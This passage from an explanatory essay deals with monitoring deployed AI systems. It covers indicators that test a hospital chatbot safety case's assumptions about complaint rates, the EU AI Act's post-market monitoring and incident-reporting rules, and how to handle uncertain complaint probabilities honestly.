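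An indicator can be a count of crashes or a measurement that tests one of the argument's assumptions. Suppose the safety case for a self-driving car depends on its cameras detecting nearly all pedestrians at 50 metres. By continually comparing the cameras with another sensor, engineers can find out if this assumption is wrong before the car hits anyone.

The hospital could use indicators like these for its claim about broken answers:

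| Assumption | Measurement | Reopen the claim if |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints reach the safety team | 20 test complaints a week | fewer than 18 arrive |
| Users complain about broken answers | complaints after each outage in the server records | there are fewer than 6 per 1,000 broken answers |
| The system is unchanged | version number of the model in use | it differs from the one in the claim |
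| The users are similar | share of conversations from new sites or languages | it passes 10 percent |

The 6 per 1,000 is the lowest acceptable p from the previous calculation. If p is still 0.018, an outage that cut off 2,000 answers should produce about 36 complaints. If only eight arrived, the estimated p would be 4 per 1,000, which is too low to support the claim, although a manager who looked only at the complaint count might take it as good news.

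A small outage is a poor test of the complaint channel. If 100 answers break off, the hospital should expect fewer than two complaints even when the channel works, so it should combine several outages before applying the threshold. The thresholds of 18 test complaints and 10 percent are matters of judgment, and the hospital should set them before it sees the measurements.

It can't build an equivalent indicator for wrong advice from its server records, because they don't show whether advice was wrong. It would have to review random conversations repeatedly, which gives only a loose upper limit when p may be as low as 0.0002.

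### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to monitor some AI systems after release. Mengesha and colleagues describe the main provisions. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as certain tools used in hiring or medicine, to collect and analyse relevant data from the field. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Measure 3.5 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show compliance, covers monitoring these models after release.

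The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The act originally set August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules. A provider should therefore check which date now applies to its type of product.

Article 72 and the code both require companies to gather data by a range of methods, not just wait for complaints. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies how to analyse the data. A provider that divides the number of complaints by the number of users has analysed its data, though it may have missed 99 percent of the harm. Neither text appears to require an estimate of the share missed.

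Incident reports depend even more on detection. The deadlines in Article 73 start when the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, and the provider must report it only if there is a causal link with the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. An incident therefore goes unreported if nobody notices it or if a doctor attributes it to old age. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. Reports on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them.

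Companies may also hesitate to report doubtful cases to an authority that can punish them. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and found that few systems both hold companies accountable and help an industry learn from its mistakes. American aviation has a separate voluntary system, which NASA runs because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. NASA can promise to protect the identity of people who report, and the system offers them some legal protection.

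Other jurisdictions concentrate on providing a channel for complaints. Wei and Heim report that China requires providers of generative AI to let users report problems, and that California's law created a public hotline. New York City also had a hotline, but most of the state auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. A regulator could partly address this problem at little cost by asking each provider to test its channel and publish how many test complaints arrived.

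### Are the probabilities invented?

A sceptic could object that this arithmetic makes guesswork look scientific. The doctors had little evidence for their estimate of how often patients would blame the chatbot. Multiplying that guess by two other uncertain numbers and attaching "95 percent confidence" to the result could make a safety case more misleading than one that only reported no complaints.

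The objection holds for single figures. If the hospital had put p at 0.001 for wrong advice and reported a limit of 6 in 1,000, a reader would not know that the true limit might be five times as high. The 95 percent confidence level also accounts only for chance in who complained, not for the possibility that p is wrong. The safety case should therefore give the limit for both ends of the range, and the decision should depend on the worse one.

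Even that may not be cautious enough. Salako and Muhammad show that an assumption that looks conservative can still lead to an optimistic answer. The lowest p in the range does not account for a broken channel, where p is zero, so the hospital needs test complaints as well as a wide range.

A company that leaves p out of its safety case is in effect assuming that p is 1, which is worse than almost any guess a doctor would make. If it instead writes "0.2 to 0.5, from the opinions of four doctors", a reviewer can at least see which number to challenge and what research would improve it.

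A company could also choose its range to get the answer it wants. One safeguard is to write the range down before anyone opens the complaint log. Another is to work backwards from the claim, which requires no estimate of p. For an absence of complaints to show that wrong advice occurs in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations, at least 6 of every 1,000 users who received wrong advice would have to complain successfully. The reviewer can then ask whether there is good reason to believe that. In the example, only the most optimistic part of the hospital's range reaches that figure, so the hospital should drop the claim and rely on its doctors' review of conversations.

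If nobody can give a defensible range, the hospital should not make one up. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate when the plausible values span more than a factor of 100, and the same rule would work here. The range for wrong advice spans a factor of about 38, so it is just narrow enough to state. For unequal quality, where p may be zero, the hospital should write "complaints provide no evidence about this harm" in the safety case, followed by the results of the language comparison or, if it hasn't done one, the date by which it will.
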